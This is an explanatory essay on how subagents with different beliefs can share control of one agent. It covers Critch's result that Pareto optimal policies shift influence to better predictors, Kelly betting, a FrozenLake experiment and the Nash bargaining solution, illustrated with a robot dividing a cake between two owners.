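# Nash bargaining or betting: how subagents with different beliefs can share control of one agent

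## Subagents that disagree, and two ways to share control

A subagent is a part of an agent that has its own beliefs and aims, or that a theorist models as having them. Decision theory usually treats an agent as one unit, with one set of probabilities and one set of preferences. In models with subagents, several parts share a body, mind or machine, and the theorist has to explain how their separate opinions lead to a single course of action.

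When subagents differ only in what they want, sharing control is a familiar problem in the economics of collective choice. It becomes harder when they also expect different things, because some will turn out to be wrong and the agent needs a rule for what happens to them. One method is betting, in which subagents stake their influence on what the agent will observe, and control passes to whichever predicts best. The other is bargaining, in which they agree on a plan in advance. The plan may guarantee each subagent a minimum of influence or expected benefit that it cannot lose or trade away. The best-known formula for such an agreement, the Nash bargain, selects the option with the largest product of the subagents' gains over what each would get with no agreement.

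### Where subagents come from

A person with conflicting goals is an everyday example of subagents that disagree. In *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, Schrage (2026) treats the dieter who buys ice cream and the dieter who eats it at midnight as separate players in a game, with different information and utility functions. He connects this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's commitment devices, such as the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast, and to Richard Thaler's "planner-doer" model, in which one self chooses and another lives with the result.

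A more formal argument for committees inside a single agent starts with someone who will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. No utility function over toppings describes this person. If it ranked one pizza higher, they would accept one of the swaps, and if it ranked the two equally, they would be willing to make either. The essay *Why Subagents?* models the person as a committee of two, one member who cares about pepperoni and one who cares about mushrooms, each with a veto. According to the essay, some committee of this kind fits any preferences that do not run in a circle. Its main example is an efficient financial market, which has no utility function even though nobody can drain money from it by trading in circles. A later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, attributes this to path dependence, because what a market will buy depends on how past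 trades have distributed wealth among the traders. The original argument leaves out uncertainty, so its committee members differ only in their preferences, not in their beliefs.

Subagents can differ in both beliefs and values when a single agent is unsure what to value. Suppose a machine has to learn whether people care about puppies or about rainbows. Each hypothesis includes a belief about the world, such as that people love puppies, and a matching utility function. *Geometric UDT*, an essay on decision theory, proposes that the machine treat the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain.

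The parties sharing control can also be separate people or nations. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how a domestic robot should compromise between the couple who bought it, or a very powerful AI system between two nations that deploy it together. Owners who cannot agree on how a shared machine should behave may end up with separate machines, which between nations could mean an arms race. Although the owners are outside the machine, its behaviour has to serve both of their outlooks, and the mathematics is the same as for two parts of one mind.

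Neural networks are the least settled case. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model a network as a pool of subagents, each with its own probabilities, welfare function and weight. They warn that these subagents need not match any circuit or persona found in a trained model. They also prove that any probability distribution that rules nothing out can be split into any number of distinct components. The division into subagents is therefore partly the modeller's choice, which matters to anyone who wants to guarantee each subagent a share. A co-owner of a robot has an obvious claim to a share, but it is much less clear what claim a component has if an equally good division of the network would have left it out.

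### The cake and the sensor

We can compare the two procedures using a small example that Critch introduced and that Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) reused in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to find a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half, and each owner cares only about their own portion.

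| What the robot does | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Before it acts, the robot looks at the cake through a sensor that will show either a red or green tint. Alice is 90% sure the tint will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The tint doesn't affect how much either of them values the cake. Both know all of this, and each knows that the other knows it.

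They consider two rules. Under the colour rule, Alice gets the whole cake if the sensor shows red and Bob gets it if the sensor shows green. Each owner expects to win, but one of them will go without cake. Under the even rule, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever the colour, so the share each owner expects doesn't depend on their forecast.

To compare such rules exactly takes a few definitions. Write $P_i$ for the beliefs of subagent $i$, the probabilities it gives to the things that might happen. Those it starts from, before it observes anything, are its prior: Alice's prior puts $P_A(\text{red})$ at 0.9. Write $U_i$ for its utility function, which puts a number on each outcome, as Bob's puts 20 on half a cake for Bob. Beliefs and utilities combine in expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the sum of the utilities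 of a gamble's possible results, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU = \sum_k p_k \, u(x_k)$$

A fair coin toss for the whole cake is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 to Alice, so she prefers half the cake for certain. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices all maximize the expectation of one utility function under one set of probabilities.

Such agents obey the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third prospect into two options must not reverse the preference between them. Alice prefers a guaranteed half of the cake to the coin toss, so she must still prefer it if both offers also carry a one-in-six chance that the cake falls on the floor first. The axiom seems reasonable for one person, but it is more open to dispute for a group, because the members may care about how a gamble spreads its prizes among them.

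A policy, written $\pi$, is a plan that specifies what the agent does after every possible observation. The colour rule and the even rule are both policies. With two colours and three actions, there are nine such plans. Critch also allows the robot to choose between two plans by tossing a coin at the start, then stick to the chosen plan. $E_i[U_i;\pi]$ is the utility that subagent $i$ expects from policy $\pi$ according to its own beliefs.

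A policy is ex ante Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one subagent and worse for none, each judging by its own beliefs before any observation. Reversing the colour rule, so that Alice gets the cake on green and Bob gets it on red, fails this test because both prefer the original rule. Always giving Alice the whole cake passes, even though Bob gets nothing, because any change that helped him would make her worse off. Critch notes that a policy of serving one nation and ignoring another is also Pareto optimal, but no one would expect both nations to agree to it.

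Influence is the weight $w_i$ that a subagent's interests carry when the whole agent chooses. The weights are never negative and add up to one, and the agent picks whatever makes

$$w_A\,E_A[U_A] + w_B\,E_B[U_B]$$

as large as possible. With $w_A = 1$ the robot ignores Bob. The weights also do a humbler job. Utility has no natural unit, and if Bob multiplied all his numbers by ten his own choices would stay the same while his term in the sum grew tenfold. Part of what a weight does is to set the rate at which the agent converts one subagent's utility into another's.

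Alice and Bob can still disagree after hearing each other's opinions. In an interview, Filan (2020), Daniel Filan asked Critch about a version of this, citing the game theorist Robert Aumann's proof that two people with the same prior cannot keep disagreeing once their current opinions are common knowledge between them. Critch replied that real people start from different priors because their genes and culture differ before they ever meet. In his model, the owners already know each other's opinions and neither wants to revise further, so any remaining disagreement comes from their priors. The question hardly arises for hypotheses inside one mind, since a hypothesis consists of a particular set of expectations and would be a different hypothesis without them.

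### A say over beliefs, over values and over actions

A subagent can influence what the whole agent expects, what it aims for, or what it does. The subagent could lose one of these kinds of influence and keep the others.

Suppose first that the robot needs a single forecast of the colour, and gives Alice's opinion a weight of three quarters and Bob's one quarter. A weighted average puts the chance of red at 70%. Another common method, geometric pooling, raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them, which gives 75%. If the sensor then shows red, the robot has some reason to trust Alice more about sensors in future. Few people would object to Bob losing influence this way, since a large part of learning is discounting sources that predict badly.

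Bob's mistake about the tint is no evidence that his hunger counts for less, so it gives no reason to reduce his say over values. In the interview with Filan, Critch similarly said that we leave people's preferences as they are, or try to, whereas people can correct one another's beliefs by sharing information. Yet under the colour rule, Bob loses his cake because of a mistaken belief. Critch proved that, in general, ex ante Pareto optimal policies give a subagent's utility function more weight when its forecasts are better.

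The natural remedy is to combine the members' beliefs separately from their values, but Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) showed in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that this leads to a dictatorship over beliefs under two conditions. The group must adopt any belief its members all share, and its decisions must always be Pareto optimal. If the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values, it can meet both conditions only by adopting one member's probabilities and ignoring everyone else's.

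Later work avoids this problem by requiring less than full Pareto optimality. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler weaken the Pareto condition and derive a group that averages its members' beliefs and, separately, their utilities. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) requires the group to maximize expected utility and to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Together with continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, these requirements allow only rules that average values and pool beliefs geometrically. Both approaches let a group keep its beliefs separate from its values, but the group may then reject a plan that all its members prefer. A robot built this way, with equal weights for Alice and Bob, would put the chance of red at one half, add up the owners' utilities and cut the cake in two, even if both owners preferred another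 plan.

Subagents can also have rights over actions. One might have a veto, as on the pizza committee, or sole charge of some kinds of decision, or every second turn. These rights don't depend on anyone's forecasts. They also differ from a weight on values, because a gradual change in weight can change the agent's actions abruptly. If the robot maximizes the weighted sum of the cake's worth to each owner, Alice's weight can rise from one half to three fifths and the robot will still cut the cake in two, but once her weight passes two thirds, she gets all of it. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* notes that, in general, small shifts of weight often change nothing, while at certain tipping points the best strategy changes completely. The essay also warns against thinking of weight as money, because a subagent does not spend weight to get things done. Weight behaves more like a price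 or an exchange rate.

Because of these jumps, guaranteeing Bob a minimum amount of influence does not guarantee him a minimum benefit. Even if his weight never falls below one quarter, he may still get no cake, because Alice takes all of it when she has three quarters of the weight.

Bob's forecast affects his share of the cake only if the owners choose the colour rule. The stakes are small with one cake and one sensor reading, but a machine that runs for years, or a mind that lasts a lifetime, makes many observations, and a subagent that keeps predicting them wrongly could end up with almost no weight. Should a subagent be able to lose its influence by predicting badly?

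## How bets move influence to the best predictor

Subagents who insist on an ex ante Pareto optimal policy implicitly agree to lose influence when they predict badly. Critch proved this in January 2017 for any policy that gives each subagent some weight at the start. Later that year, Critch and Russell (2017) gave a tidier version of the proof in *Servant of Many Masters*. The argument uses only elementary geometry and the rules of probability, and we can follow all of it using the example of Alice, Bob and the cake.

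### Why both owners want the bet

Alice is 90% sure of a red tint, so the colour rule is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 to her. Bob is 90% sure of green, so it is also worth 27 to him. The even rule gives each of them a guaranteed 20. Both therefore prefer the colour rule, but only because they disagree about the colour. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would value the colour rule at 15 for each of them and recommend the even rule.

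The colour rule is one of the nine plans open to the robot. This table gives the utility each owner expects from each plan, with Alice's figure first and Bob's second.

| | On green, all to Alice | On green, half each | On green, all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On red, all to Alice** | 30, 0 | 29, 18 | 27, 27 |
| **On red, half each** | 21, 2 | 20, 20 | 18, 29 |
| **On red, all to Bob** | 3, 3 | 2, 21 | 0, 30 |

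Each plan is a point on a graph, with Alice's expectation along the horizontal axis and Bob's up the vertical one. If the robot lets its opening coin toss choose between two plans, following $\pi$ with probability $p$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, each subagent's expectation is the weighted average of the two:

$$E_i[U_i;\,p\pi+(1-p)\pi'] = p\,E_i[U_i;\pi]+(1-p)\,E_i[U_i;\pi']$$

A toss between two plans therefore lands on the straight line between their points, and the robot can reach any point on that line by varying the odds. The plans and their mixtures fill a convex polygon, a shape with straight sides and no dents. The Pareto optimal policies lie along its upper right-hand edge, because anywhere else the robot could do better for one owner without hurting the other. Five of the nine plans are corners of this edge: the three in the top row of the table and the other two in the right-hand column.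 The even rule lies well inside the polygon.

Because the polygon has no dents, we can lay a ruler against any point on its edge so that the whole shape lies on one side. The ruler's tilt corresponds to a pair of weights, and the point it touches has the largest value of $w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]$ in the polygon. So every Pareto optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the subagents' expectations. Conversely, any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are above zero. If Bob's weight were zero, the robot might not help him even when doing so wouldn't hurt Alice.

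With equal weights, the colour rule scores 27 and the next best plan scores 23.5. The colour rule is the best plan for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 (roughly 18% to 82%). The robot plans to give her the whole cake whatever the colour only when her weight passes 18/19 (about 95%).

### What an observation does to the weights

These weights apply to whole policies, which the owners compare before the robot has looked at anything. To find out what the weights imply afterwards, we can split each subagent's expectation according to what the robot might observe:

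$$E_i[U_i;\pi]=\sum_o P_i(o)\,E_i[U_i\mid o,\pi(o)]$$

Here $o$ is an observation and $\pi(o)$ is what the policy does in response. The weighted sum then becomes

$$\sum_o\Big(\sum_i w_i\,P_i(o)\,E_i[U_i\mid o,\pi(o)]\Big)$$

The robot's response to red appears only in the term for red, and its response to green only in the term for green, so it can maximize each term separately. In each term, a subagent's original weight comes multiplied by the probability that this subagent gave to the observation. Rescaling the new weights so that they add up to one makes no difference to which action scores highest, and it gives the formula

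$$w_i(o)=\frac{w_i\,P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with influence in place of probability.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the sensor shows red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 90% and 10%. With these weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, cutting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake, following the colour rule without a separate record of the bet.

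The robot's decision after the observation always matches the one its owners would have made in advance. If half a cake were worth more than 27 to each of them, both would prefer the even rule at the outset, and a robot with weights of 90% and 10% would also cut the cake on seeing red. In the original example, Bob's remaining 10% brings him no cake when the robot sees red. His weight is so small because he thought red very unlikely, and so cared little beforehand about what the robot would do in that case.

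When the robot makes many observations, the same formula applies to the whole sequence. $P_i(o)$ is then the probability that subagent $i$ gave to everything the robot has seen, taking the robot's actions as given, so a subagent earns no credit for predicting what the robot would do. The proof works backwards from the final decision, finding the best last action for every possible history and then the best action before that. At each step, the robot must use Alice's beliefs to judge how well an action serves Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge how well it serves Bob.

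Critch checked every case and found that no robot with fixed weights can give both owners the 27 that the colour rule offers. If Alice's weight is below one third, Bob always gets the cake; between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts it; above two thirds, Alice always gets it. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between cutting the cake and giving it to Bob. Even if it lets the colour break the tie, Alice can expect at most 20. Likewise, Bob can expect at most 20 when Alice's weight is exactly two thirds.

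Fixed weights work when the subagents share the same beliefs. They all assign the same probability to any given observation, so that probability cancels out of the formula and nobody's weight changes. The formula then reduces to the economist John Harsanyi's older result that a group should maximize a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities. In Critch's theorem, influence shifts because the subagents' predictions differ, and conflicting values alone never shift it.

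### How a minority fades

A subagent starts with 10% of the influence and its only rival has 90%. At every observation, the smaller subagent assigns half as much probability as its rival to what actually happens, for example 40% when the rival assigns 80%. Each observation therefore halves the ratio of its influence to its rival's, which falls from 1 to 9 at the start to 1 to 9,216 after ten observations.

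| Observations | Influence of the smaller subagent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.011% |

Changes in influence depend only on the ratio between the two forecasts. A subagent that predicts poorly still gains influence if its rivals do worse, and one that predicts fairly well loses influence to a rival that predicts slightly better for long enough. The smaller subagent can in principle recover, since ten observations that favoured it two to one would bring its weight back to 10%. By then, though, the whole agent may have made its important decisions with almost no regard for that subagent's interests. A subagent that gives probability zero to something that then happens immediately and permanently loses all its weight.

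Subagents accept these terms because each expects to gain from them. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that her weight will rise to 90% and a 10% chance that it will fall to 10%, so on average she expects to hold 82% of the influence after one look at the cake. Bob also expects to hold 82%, though they cannot both be right.

### One agent with a mixture prior

We can treat the weights as probabilities because they behave like them. Critch constructs a single decision problem that begins with the toss of a weighted coin. If the coin comes up heads, which happens with probability $w_A$, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is correct. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and his utility function is correct. The agent never sees the coin and has to infer the result from its observations.

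The expected utility of a policy in this combined problem is exactly the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expectations. A Pareto optimal policy for two subagents is therefore also an optimal policy for one agent, whose prior is the mixture

$$P(o)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(o)$$

This agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. It has one prior, which it updates by Bayes' rule, and one utility function, which depends on the hidden coin as well as on who gets the cake. An observer could describe its behaviour without mentioning subagents. In that sense, betting turns the committee into a single agent that is unsure both how the world works and what to want, and that treats evidence about the first as evidence about the second.

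The coin that links "is" and "ought" is a fiction that makes the mathematics work. Critch points out that philosophers often regard mixing the two in this way as a mistake, but that many people still feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. Someone implicitly following a Pareto optimal policy for several outlooks might feel this way while one outlook was gaining weight over the others.

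The link seems stranger for some kinds of subagents than for others. The machine that has to learn whether people care about puppies or rainbows has good reason to connect the two questions, because evidence that people love puppies bears on what it should do for them. For two owners of a robot, the connection exists only because they agreed to a policy that creates it.

### The frozen lake experiment

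Desai and colleagues built a small agent of this kind to observe how the weights change. They used FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time to reach a goal, and modified it to include a goal for each of two owners. Owner 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Owner 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that a move would fail with probability 0.2 and leave the agent on an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed a policy for the combined problem using a planning method that evaluated 331 possible divisions of weight, then ran that policy in a world matching each owner's beliefs.

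In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right-hand corner. Each successful move cut Owner 2's weight relative to Owner 1's by a fifth, because Owner 2 had given success a probability of 0.8 and Owner 1 had given it 1. After eight successes in a row, Owner 2's relative weight had dropped to about a sixth of its starting value (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). In the ninth frame of the recording, the agent turned downwards and went to goal 1 instead.

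On the slippery lake, the first move happened to fail. Owner 1 had considered this impossible, so Owner 1's weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2. Owner 2, who was less confident, had allowed for successful moves and so lost influence gradually.

The researchers also wanted to know when a losing owner would notice, since an owner who expects nothing more from a shared machine may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each position along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations in the world that the losing owner believed in and averaged the rewards to estimate what that owner would expect to receive. Owner 2 would have lost influence for eight moves while still expecting a good chance of success, and the estimate dropped sharply only when the agent turned away in the ninth frame. Owner 1's estimate would have dropped sharply as soon as the first move failed.

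The experiment illustrates the theorem but does little to test it, because the agent followed a policy that the researchers had computed from the theorem. A conference referee for the paper by Desai and colleagues asked for more experiments and for an environment that the agent could only partly observe, which the theory allows. In the frozen lake environment, the agent always knew which square it was on.

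### Why Kelly bettors follow Bayes' rule

Critch describes the shifting weights as bets that the agent settles between its owners. Real bets with money can produce exactly the same numbers, provided that everyone follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. A Kelly bettor stakes whatever share of their wealth makes the expected logarithm of that wealth as large as possible. If a ticket that pays one dollar on red costs $p_m$ dollars, and the bettor believes that the chance of red is some higher number $p$, the share to stake is

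$$f=\frac{p-p_m}{1-p_m}$$

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when everyone in a market bets this way, the price that balances the bets on both sides is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth: $p_m=\sum_i w_i p_i$. If the event happens, each bettor's share of the total wealth changes from $w_i$ to $w_i p_i/p_m$, which is Critch's formula with wealth in place of influence.

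Suppose Alice and Bob bet on the tint with 50 dollars each. A ticket on red costs 50 cents, so Alice stakes (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%, of her money on red. Bob stakes 80% of his on green. If the sensor shows red, Alice collects Bob's 40 dollars, leaving her with 90 dollars and him with 10.

In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Abram Demski explains why Kelly betting matches Bayes' rule. Kelly bettors end up with the same money as people who stake everything, dividing it between the two sides in proportion to their beliefs. Alice would put 45 dollars on red and 5 on green, and Bob would do the reverse. If red comes up, those who backed it share the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on red, so Alice takes 90 of the 100 dollars. Bayes' rule works the same way with probability. It divides each hypothesis's probability among the possible observations and keeps the part assigned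 to the one that occurs. Demski worked this out after fellow researcher Scott Garrabrant informally suggested that some class of "nice" agents would Kelly bet their influence.

Kelly betting also makes it hard to tell a group from an individual. Suppose Alice has 75 dollars and Bob has 25, and an outsider offers them even odds on the tint. Alice bets 60 on red and Bob bets 20 on green, for a net bet of 40 on red. One person with 100 dollars and a 70% belief in red, the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, would also bet 40 on red. If red comes up, the pair and the individual would each have 140 dollars. The disagreement shows only in how the pair's money is split, with Alice now owning a little over 96% of it.

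Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and random beliefs about the probability of an event, which had an even chance of happening in each round. The bettors never changed their beliefs, but the market price still closely followed how often the event had happened so far, because money kept moving to the bettors whose beliefs were nearest to that frequency. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest bettors were those who put its probability at around two thirds. The spread of wealth matched what a single Bayesian would have believed after the same 15 rounds if they had started with no view about the event's probability.

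A forecast's score here is the natural logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the market's total score can never exceed that of any bettor $i$ by more than $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the bettor's initial share of wealth. If the best predictor began with 10% of the wealth, the market's excess is at most 2.3 over all rounds combined. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. Subagents therefore have a good reason to let influence follow accuracy, because the whole will predict almost as well as its best member without anyone having to know in advance which member that is.

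More cautious bettors lose their money more slowly. Some gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to averaging one's own belief with the market price and then following the full Kelly rule. When all 100 simulated bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, their wealth remained much more evenly spread after 150 rounds. The price also became more volatile, as if recent events counted for more than older ones. A bettor who stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount can lose no more than a fifth of their wealth in any one round. A long run of such losses can still take nearly all of it, so this caution slows a minority's decline but does not guarantee it a share.

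### Bets that a selfish subagent would refuse

Demski argues that self-interest does not explain how much influence subagents bet, even if each trusts its own forecasts. According to the essay "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility", the best reasons for following the Kelly criterion depend on valuing money logarithmically, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Subagents rarely value influence this way, because a change in influence matters only when it crosses a threshold where the agent's best action changes. The Bayesian formula ignores these thresholds, but a selfish subagent would seek bets that might carry it across one in the right direction, avoid bets that might carry it across one in the wrong direction, and be indifferent to the rest.

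In the cake example, suppose the robot starts with a fixed weight of 70% on Alice, which is enough to give her the whole cake whatever the sensor shows, for a utility of 30. Bob proposes that they instead update the weights by Bayes' rule. If the tint is red, Alice's weight will rise to about 95%, but she would have had the cake anyway. If it is green, her weight will fall to about 21% and Bob will get the cake. By her own beliefs, the change lowers Alice's expected utility from 30 to 27, so if she cares only about cake, she should turn it down.

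But the change raises Bob's expectation from 0 to 27. A robot that gives Alice's expectations a weight of 70% and Bob's 30% would count this as a clear improvement, because the weighted sum rises from 21 to 27. Demski therefore calls these bets altruistic, meaning that subagents make them for the good of the coalition and not for their own. The bets are justified because the policy as a whole is Pareto optimal.

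Some of these bets require no sacrifice. If Alice and Bob were about to adopt the even rule, both would gladly exchange it for the colour rule on selfish grounds, because each expects 27 from it instead of 20. Alice's refusal in the other case is consistent with Critch's theorem. Always giving her the cake is also a Pareto optimal policy, and it corresponds to a starting weight of more than 95% on her, so high that even a green tint cannot bring her weight below two thirds. The theorem implies that some set of starting weights will describe any Pareto optimal policy the subagents choose, but not that a subagent that already controls the agent must put that control at risk.

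### Critch's reservations

In his interview with Filan, Critch said that his theorem was not normative and that he thought the dynamics it describes could lead to many bad outcomes. He became interested in Pareto optimality because he wanted people to cooperate over powerful AI systems instead of fighting for control of them. If a plan could be improved for one party without harming the other, the first party may prefer to walk away, and cooperation then fails for no good reason. A Pareto optimal plan avoids this waste, but partly by exploiting the parties' mistakes.

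Critch illustrated the problem with the podcast they were recording. Suppose he had agreed to appear because he thought the recording software respected his privacy, while Filan knew that it did not. His false belief would have led him to cooperate, and he would have suffered as a result. An interview ends after an hour or so, but an AI system built on the theorem would settle another small bet at every time step, and the party with the less accurate beliefs would keep losing. When Filan asked how the research might do harm, Critch said that someone might simply take the formula and run it. People would agree to an arrangement that looked excellent to all of them at the start, and some would end up much worse off than they had expected.

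Filan suggested that most people seem to accept institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch was reluctant to speak for most people and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. He had worked in finance and thought the stock market did some good, but he objected that it heaps resources on the people who predict it best. Filan replied that an investor who knows nothing about individual companies can buy an index fund and do reasonably well. Similarly, in the formula, a subagent that always makes the same forecast as the whole neither gains nor loses weight. But a subagent with firm beliefs of its own would have to give them up to do this, and it will see no reason to while it still expects to win.

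The parties might also refuse the deal. One referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair outcome to an unfair but Pareto optimal one. Parties who sign may later change their minds, and Critch and Russell caution that such contracts will lead to more successful negotiations only if the parties remain willing to honour them after losing the implicit bets. Economists have separately disputed whether agreement in advance is a good enough standard.

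Critch told Filan that he would like a way of negotiating that did reasonably well on both cooperation and fairness, perhaps by adding fairness as a constraint, but that he had no theorem for how to balance them. His 2017 result also doesn't specify the starting weights, so Alice and Bob may both want a Pareto optimal policy but still have to bargain over which one. Critch notes that some weights can leave a party with less than it would get without an agreement.

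## The Nash bargain over a whole policy

Alice and Bob still have to settle which Pareto optimal policy the robot will follow. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave a formula for such choices. The formula picks one point on the edge of the polygon, but it does not stop subagents from betting.

### A product of gains

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each assigns a value to every item. The disagreement point is no swap, which leaves both with a gain of zero. Nash's formula selects the swap in which Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack everything except the hat. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill also kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall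 to 56. The sum of their gains would rise from 17 to 18, so under a rule that maximized the sum, Bill would keep the ball.

Subagents who bargain over a policy look for the $\pi$ that makes

$$\prod_i \big(E_i[U_i;\pi]-d_i\big)^{w_i}$$

as large as possible, considering only policies that leave no subagent below its disagreement point $d_i$. The exponents $w_i$ are positive, add up to one and measure bargaining power. When they are equal, the formula gives the same answer as Nash's plain product. They do a different job from the weights that multiply expectations in a sum, although every bargain implies a set of those weights as well.

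Each expectation uses that subagent's own beliefs. Nash did not need to specify this, because his bargainers agree on the odds of every gamble they face. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, derived a similar product for people whose beliefs differ. He requires society to prefer any plan that all its members prefer. He also requires that society's ranking of two plans stay the same when someone adds an outcome that each person finds at least as good as their original worst outcome. With a continuity condition, these requirements leave only weighted products in which each person's gain is measured from their own worst outcome, which for Alice and Bob is getting no cake.

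Maximizing the product selects the same policy even if someone rescales their utility function, whereas maximizing a weighted sum may not. If Bob multiplies all his utilities by ten and adds five, his disagreement point changes in the same way. The five cancels when his disagreement point is subtracted, and the ten multiplies every policy's product by $10^{w_B}$, so the same policy still has the largest product.

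The formula also gives every subagent a gain if, for each one, some policy makes it better off without pushing any other below its disagreement point. A random choice among these policies gives every subagent a positive expected gain, so the product of the gains is above zero. A policy that leaves even one subagent with no gain has a product of zero, so it cannot be the maximum.

This protection applies to what each subagent expects, which can be very different from what it gets. Suppose Alice has 99% of the bargaining power, Bob has 1%, and neither gets any cake if they disagree. A weighted sum with those weights would always give Alice the cake. The Nash bargain starts with a random draw that Bob has a 30% chance of winning. If he wins, he gets half the cake on green. Otherwise, Alice gets all of it. Bob thinks green is 90% likely, so he expects 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4. Alice thinks green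 is 10% likely, so she thinks he has only a 3% chance of getting any cake.

### Nash's four axioms

Nash derived the product from conditions that he thought a bargain between rational people should meet. Theorists usually count four. The bargain must be Pareto optimal. It must not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties must gain equally, a condition that Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. Finally, if the parties would choose an option from a set, they must still choose it when other options are removed and the disagreement point stays the same. Economists call this last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

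To prove this, we can choose units so that the point with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of that pair with (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line $u_1+u_2=2$. If every point in the square were available, (1, 1) would be the bargain by symmetry and Pareto optimality. The actual options are a subset of the square that includes (1, 1), so by the fourth condition it is still the bargain.

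Symmetry is the easiest condition to give up for subagents, since a hypothesis that an agent thinks 90% likely deserves more influence than one it thinks 10% likely. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies how distant agents with different goals might settle on a compromise without communicating. He reports that the other three conditions allow exactly the family of products with unequal exponents. He also describes a separate argument for the formula, in which two parties take turns making offers and the talks have some chance of collapsing at each step. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the deal they reach approaches the Nash bargain.

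Ignoring units makes sense for strangers whose utilities have no common scale, but it is harder to defend inside one mind, where one subagent may have much more at stake than another.

Critics have long objected to the fourth condition, because a party whose best possible result improves might reasonably hope for more, even if the bargain would never have reached that result. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different axioms and derives a different unique solution. As Treutlein explains it, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the cake example, this solution is also the colour rule, which gives each owner an expected 27 out of a possible 30.

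Of the four, Pareto optimality is the one that subagents with different beliefs have the most reason to question, though it may look the safest. The economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs, like the owners' support for the colour rule, and argued that society need not respect it. Sprumont replies that the probabilities in a model of choice may reflect more than forecasts. A man whose wife is gravely ill might give little weight to the possibility of her death because he would not enjoy life without her, even though he thinks she will probably die. It would be dangerous to overrule people for making mistaken forecasts when their probabilities aren't forecasts. This defence does little for the colour rule, since Alice's 90% is just a forecast about a sensor.

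### Why the bargain permits bets

A Nash bargain over complete policies is always ex ante Pareto optimal. If another policy were better for one subagent and worse for none, it would increase one gain and reduce none, so the product of the gains would be larger. By Critch's theorem, an agent that carries out the bargain must shift influence towards the subagents that predict best.

We can also work out how much influence each subagent starts with. The policy with the largest product also has the largest logarithm of the product, $\sum_i w_i\ln(E_i[U_i;\pi]-d_i)$. Call it $\pi^*$, and suppose the agent replaces it with some other policy $\pi$ with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. The logarithm then changes by approximately

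$$\varepsilon\sum_i \frac{w_i}{E_i[U_i;\pi^*]-d_i}\Big(E_i[U_i;\pi]-E_i[U_i;\pi^*]\Big)$$

Since $\pi^*$ is already the best policy, this change cannot be positive for any $\pi$. It follows that $\pi^*$ also maximizes a weighted sum of the subagents' expectations, with weights in proportion to

$$\lambda_i=\frac{w_i}{E_i[U_i;\pi^*]-d_i}$$

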